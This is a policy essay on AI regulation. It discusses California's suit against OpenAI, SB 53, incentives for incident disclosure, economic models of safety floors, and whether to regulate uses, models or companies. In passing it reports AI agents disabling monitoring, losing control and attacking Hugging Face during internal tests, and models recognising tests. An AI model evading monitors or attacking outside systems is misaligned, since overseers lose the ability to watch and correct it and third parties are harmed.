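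Bonta's case relies on statements of the first kind. He alleges OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and with constant oversight. If the monitors that read agents' reasoning weren't running on the hacking tests, as Charnock and colleagues report, "constant oversight" is hard to defend. OpenAI might answer that other safeguards were in place, or that the exact wording of its statements was more qualified than the state's summary.

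Other states have used similar arguments about ordinary products. Fortune (2026) reported that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. Customers can judge some of a chatbot's answers themselves, but they can't see the tests a company runs internally and have to rely on its description of them.

SB 53 offers a more direct route. It prohibits misleading statements about compliance with a framework, and it makes failure to follow the framework a violation even if the company never said anything false. But the law exempts statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An engineer's honest error in a published report would probably be exempt. A chief executive's false claim that every test had a monitor might also be exempt if his staff had told him it was true. The exemption gives managers some reason not to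 ask too many questions, although a court could decide that it was unreasonable not to ask.

Nobody can enforce the White House accord directly, but it could have legal consequences in the same way, which its signatories may not have expected. If a signatory told customers that an external auditor had approved its controls when the auditor had seen only a fraction of them, a state could treat the claim as deceptive.

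### Whether companies will promise less

A company can avoid making a false safety claim by keeping its word or by saying less, and saying less is usually easier. Its lawyers might replace "we monitor every test" with "we use monitoring where appropriate", which is almost impossible to prove false. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework covering certain subjects, but it doesn't set how strict the framework has to be. The Attorney General can hold a company to a demanding promise but has little to enforce if the promise is vague.

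KQED reported in July 2026 that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers. SB 53 had come into force in January, so the timing is consistent with the worry that companies promise less when their promises can be enforced. But Anthropic said it dropped its unconditional pledge because of competition, and commercial pressure might have led companies to retreat without any law. Separating the causes would require comparing how specific the frameworks were before and after January, ideally including those of developers that the law doesn't cover.

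Silence also gives a company only limited protection. A company that promises nothing may avoid a claim that it deceived people, but its agents can still be a public nuisance, because a nuisance claim depends on the company's conduct rather than its statements. In Europe, a developer that publishes less must still give the Commission its risk assessment. A frontier developer that sells to banks and hospitals may lose business if its safety policy has visibly less substance than a competitor's.

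The greater danger may be that the suit discourages developers from disclosing incidents. Much of Bonta's case comes from what OpenAI revealed, including its count of more than 80 losses of control and its report on agents that disabled monitoring. A developer that never counted such events would have had nothing to hand over. When OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, KQED noted that silence from several other developers didn't mean they had avoided similar incidents. Those developers' lawyers may now advise them to investigate less thoroughly or put less in writing.

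By contrast, Bonta's complaint that OpenAI obstructed his inquiry discourages concealment by making it part of the case, but it can only affect companies that are already under investigation. Requiring every developer to report the same kinds of loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt, would also affect companies that are not. Legislators could encourage honest reporting by treating prompt reporting as a reason for a smaller penalty and failure to report as a separate violation. With a maximum fine of $1 million, however, a developer that expected a report to lead to a suit like California's might still decide not to file it.

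## Why checks work differently on narrow and general-purpose systems

California's Department of Motor Vehicles took Cruise's driverless cars off the road about three weeks after a crash, while the state's Attorney General has to persuade a court before he can change how OpenAI tests its models. But checks on narrow systems can fail too. Employers in New York City can easily avoid auditing their hiring software, and Cruise's regulators relied on the company's account, which left out the worst part of the crash.

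| | Face-analysis software | Hiring software | Driverless cars | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a measurable standard? | Error rates, but usually no legal limit | The impact ratio, but New York City sets no minimum | Crashes and traffic violations | Only for particular abilities and procedures |
| Do tests predict behaviour in use? | Fairly well for similar photographs and the same task | Fairly well for similar applicants | Better for common situations than for rare ones | Often poorly, because uses vary and some models recognise tests |
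| Who can see a failure? | Anyone with suitable photographs | The employer or vendor, but rarely the rejected candidate | Victims, bystanders and cameras, though the company has the best records | Users see bad answers, but often only the developer can see what happens internally |
| Where does the harm arise? | In the product | In the product | On the road | In the product, or inside the company before release |
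| Can a regulator withdraw permission? | Usually not, though some places restrict its use | No, the city relies on fines | Yes, in California | The US has no permit to withdraw, but the European Commission can order a model off the market |

### Standards and tests

Two people who count the faces a product mislabels should get the same number, so one can check the other's work, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat. Evaluators can also count some things about a frontier model, such as how many practice networks it breaks into. But there is no agreement on how many is too many, or on how to combine that number with the model's knowledge of biology into one measure of danger. A developer and its critics can therefore accept the same test results and still disagree about whether the model is safe enough to sell.

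A measure isn't much use without a limit, as New York City's hiring law shows. The law sets no minimum, but legislators could add one. They couldn't set a limit on the overall danger of a general-purpose model, because no one knows how to measure it.

A system with only one job is also easier to test, because testers can collect realistic examples of that job. A Fortune article (2026) argues that tests of a general-purpose model would have to anticipate every harmful task, setting and tool, including tools that don't exist yet. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems become more complex, for example when several agents work together.

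Suppose evaluators test a model on single steps and it makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of them. A customer then uses it as an agent for 20-step jobs. If the mistakes are independent, about 18 per cent of the jobs (1 − 0.99^20) will contain at least one. The test result was correct for single steps, but a customer who expected 1 per cent of jobs to go wrong would have greatly underestimated the number.

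The Cruise crash showed that narrow systems can also surprise their testers. But robotaxis do the same job so often that many rare situations eventually turn up, and engineers can add them to the tests. Frontier developers can also add a test after each surprise, but their customers keep finding new uses.

### Who notices a failure

AI often passes through several companies before anyone uses it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a chain in which a developer trains a model, a deployer adapts it, and users put it to work. It points out that users best understand what they need the system for but may not know about weaknesses further back in the chain, and that no one has full information about the system. For example, a nurse might notice that an AI summary of a patient's notes leaves out an allergy. She can't tell whether the fault lies in the general-purpose model or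 in the hospital software built on it, and the model's developer may never hear about the error.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that reporting duties matter because without them a regulator may know nothing meaningful about a dangerous model.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examines who detected the failures in 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. The companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of them. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits brought the other 456 to light.

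They then used automated text analysis to look for evidence that companies had followed three sets of rules: the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law, and a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST. The software searched news reports and database entries for signs such as mentions of monitoring, recalls or investigations. For each relevant rule, it classed the incident as compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence to tell.

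| | Detected internally (24) | Detected by outsiders (456) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully or partly compliant with the AI Act's rule on monitoring after release | 87.5% | 5.3% |
| High or moderate alignment with the NIST framework | 95.8% | 58.1% |

The gap in the first row is very unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that internal monitoring makes companies comply. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge two selection problems. Companies that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways, which could explain the gap. The database also probably misses many failures that companies find and fix quietly, so the 24 internal cases are an unusual group. Companies probably detect more than 5 per cent of failures themselves.

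The coding creates another problem, which the paper doesn't discuss. The software classified whether a company had monitored its system partly by how the incident was detected. An incident found by internal monitoring was therefore more likely to count as evidence of monitoring, so the coding method itself produces some of the gap. The label "non-compliant" is also misleading for many of the cases, because the EU only adopted the AI Act in 2024. The label means that public reports showed no sign of the required monitoring, but a company may have monitored its system without disclosing it.

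The study can't show whether narrow and general-purpose systems differ. The incident records include the type of technology, but Mumtaz and colleagues don't break down their results by it. They link to the original database but don't provide their coded dataset. Even a new analysis of the same 480 incidents might mislead, because the researchers excluded malicious misuse, misinformation, scams and impersonation. Those exclusions may have removed many failures of general-purpose models.

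### Harm inside the company and the power to stop it

A face-analysis product does most of its harm when somebody uses it, so a customer can test it beforehand and a regulator can wait until it goes on sale. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when there was no product for customers to complain about or regulators to recall. To prevent such an attack, a checker would have to examine the company's monitors, the permissions it gives its agents, and what staff do when an agent misbehaves.

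The power to withdraw permission is also most useful against harm from a product. Of the 480 incidents, 57.5 per cent led to some form of recall, suspension or removal, but Mumtaz and colleagues note that this typically happened only after harm and under outside pressure. A regulator that controls permits can act sooner.

No US agency issues permits for frontier models, but in June 2026 the government's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this an escalation in the use of such controls. Anthropic began to restore access only after the Commerce Department allowed it, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*.

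Export controls are a poor substitute for a permit. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and that the government had taken part in testing the safeguards before the launch. By contrast, the Department of Motor Vehicles published its reasons for suspending Cruise, so other operators could see what to avoid. The June order also applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so American staff could apparently keep running the models inside the company.

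### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

One product often combines both kinds of system. A travel agency's chatbot has a single job, but it may run on a general-purpose model that another company built. Lawmakers then have to decide which company to regulate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a weak rule that applies only to the company adapting the general-purpose model can make the product less safe than no rule at all.

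They call the developer of the general-purpose model the generalist and the company that adapts it the specialist. In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero, and events happen in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, called a floor, for one or both companies.
2. The companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model and brings its safety up to a level g.
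4. The specialist adapts it and raises the safety of the final product to s.
5. The companies sell the product and share the revenue. If either would lose money, it walks away and both get nothing.

In the paper's basic example, the revenue equals s, so customers pay more for a safer product. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they share the revenue equally, their profits are

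generalist: s/2 − g²

specialist: s/2 − (s − g)²

Without any rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The generalist stops at 0.25 for the same reason, so the final product has a safety level of 0.50.

If the regulator sets a floor of 0.40 for the specialist alone, the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The generalist can now spend nothing on safety and leave the specialist to reach the floor by itself. This costs the specialist 0.40², or 0.16, and its share of the revenue is 0.20, so it still earns 0.04 and goes ahead. The generalist earns 0.20, up from 0.1875 before the rule.

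| Rule | Safety added by the generalist | Safety of the final product | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

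The table applies the paper's formulas and assumes an equal revenue split throughout. Under that split, a floor for the specialist backfires if it is between 0.375 and 0.50. Below 0.375, the generalist earns more by continuing to invest. In the paper, the companies negotiate the split after they learn the rule, which can change the numbers. In its own example, a floor of 0.49 lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49. But Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak floor will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They find the drop in safety can be larger when the generalist gets more of the revenue, which could be a concern if a few frontier developers can dictate terms to their customers.

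A strict floor for the specialist alone produces a safe product, but the generalist does as little as it can and leaves the specialist with no profit. If the specialist's costs were slightly higher than expected, it would drop the product. With floors of 0.50 for the generalist and 1.00 for the specialist, the product is just as safe and both companies earn more than they did without rules.

The two companies wouldn't agree to this without a regulator because the specialist could gain by investing less than agreed. Once the generalist had invested 0.50, the specialist could add only its usual 0.25. It would then earn about 0.31 instead of 0.25, and the generalist's profit would fall to 0.125. The generalist can foresee this, so it won't invest as much. Rules for both companies let each rely on the other, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for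 regulation.

### Whether competition removes the danger

The result depends on the specialist adding the same amount of safety whatever the generalist has done. Tsoy (2026) makes a different assumption in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* and finds no backfiring. In his model, several competing firms adapt one provider's model and pay for any accidents. Each addition to safety brings a smaller benefit than the last, so each firm has a target beyond which further work isn't worth the cost. If the provider does less, the firms do more until they reach that target.

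Suppose the target is 0.50. A firm adds 0.25 if the provider contributes 0.25, and the full 0.50 if the provider contributes nothing. A floor of 0.40 would never matter, because the firm would exceed it anyway. Tsoy says Laufer and colleagues get the backfiring result because they assume simple costs and do not directly model competition and bargaining.

Tsoy's assumptions are plausible for a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancellations, because the agency could lose those customers. They are less plausible if the product mainly harms people who aren't customers, or if the agency can't fix a fault in someone else's AI model. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and both models depend on someone making more money from a safer product.

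Both also assume that the regulator enforces the rule perfectly. If the generalist in the worked example cut its safety work to zero and the specialist then ignored the floor of 0.40, the specialist would stop at 0.25, leaving the product half as safe as it was without the rule. A lawmaker who regulates only the specialist therefore has even more reason to check that it complies.

Neither model gives much reason to fear a moderate safety floor for the generalist. Such a floor raises safety in Laufer and colleagues' model and never lowers it in Tsoy's, although a very strict one could drive the generalist out of the market. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on model developers. This is the opposite of the case that backfires, in which only the downstream company faces a floor. Local Law 144 regulates a downstream company,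 the employer, but it isn't an example of backfiring either, because it sets no floor.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and the organisations that use those systems. If a company changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, the company takes on the provider's duties and the original provider must cooperate. This resembles the solution in Laufer and colleagues' model, but most of the Act's duties concern procedures such as testing and reporting, so they don't guarantee any particular level of safety.

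### Checking uses, models or companies

Some people think authorities should check each use of a general-purpose model rather than the model itself. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), argues that a model's creator can't prevent every harmful use, just as the maker of a web browser or a calculator can't. He expects that if creators were liable for those uses, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to build models. He would instead regulate high-risk uses in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. The firm a16z, which invests in AI companies and would benefit if lawmakers agreed, makes a similar argument by comparing AI to a hammer: the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers.

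The best reason to check individual uses of an AI system is that the checker has a narrower question to answer. Nobody can measure the overall danger of a general-purpose model, but a health regulator could set a maximum error rate for a tool that uses the model to read X-rays. The regulator's staff would know which mistakes harm patients, while an evaluator at the model's developer might not. Britain has taken this approach. A minister quoted in Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* described AI systems as "regulated at the point of use by regulators who understand their sectors".

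Checks on uses come too late for risks that arise before anyone has chosen a use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, a kind of risk that a simple tool like a hammer doesn't pose. The agents weren't working for a hospital or a bank, so no sector's regulator would have been responsible. Ritchie accepts that checking uses works well for some issues, but wants Britain to add safety requirements for the most powerful models, including compulsory tests before release.

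Rules about how AI is used may also burden more companies than their supporters expect. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* discusses the objection that such rules often end up much broader in scope. For example, New York's hiring law was meant to cover thousands of employers, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. And if the same fault in a model affects hospitals, banks and schools, one fix by the developer may do more good than three separate investigations.

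Testing only the model wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack either. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers as companies rather than regulating particular models or uses. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, also favours regulating the companies that build models over judging AI mainly by its outputs.

Regulating the company fits the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic better than the alternatives. An inspector with authority over the whole company could check whether monitors run during internal tests and what managers do when staff complain, whichever model is involved. SB 53 already partly does this, because most of its duties depend on the developer's revenue and cover its conduct as well as its models. But a revenue threshold would miss a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.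 Even a perfect inspection of a frontier developer wouldn't show whether a hospital was using the developer's model for a task it does badly, so the health regulator would still have to check that.
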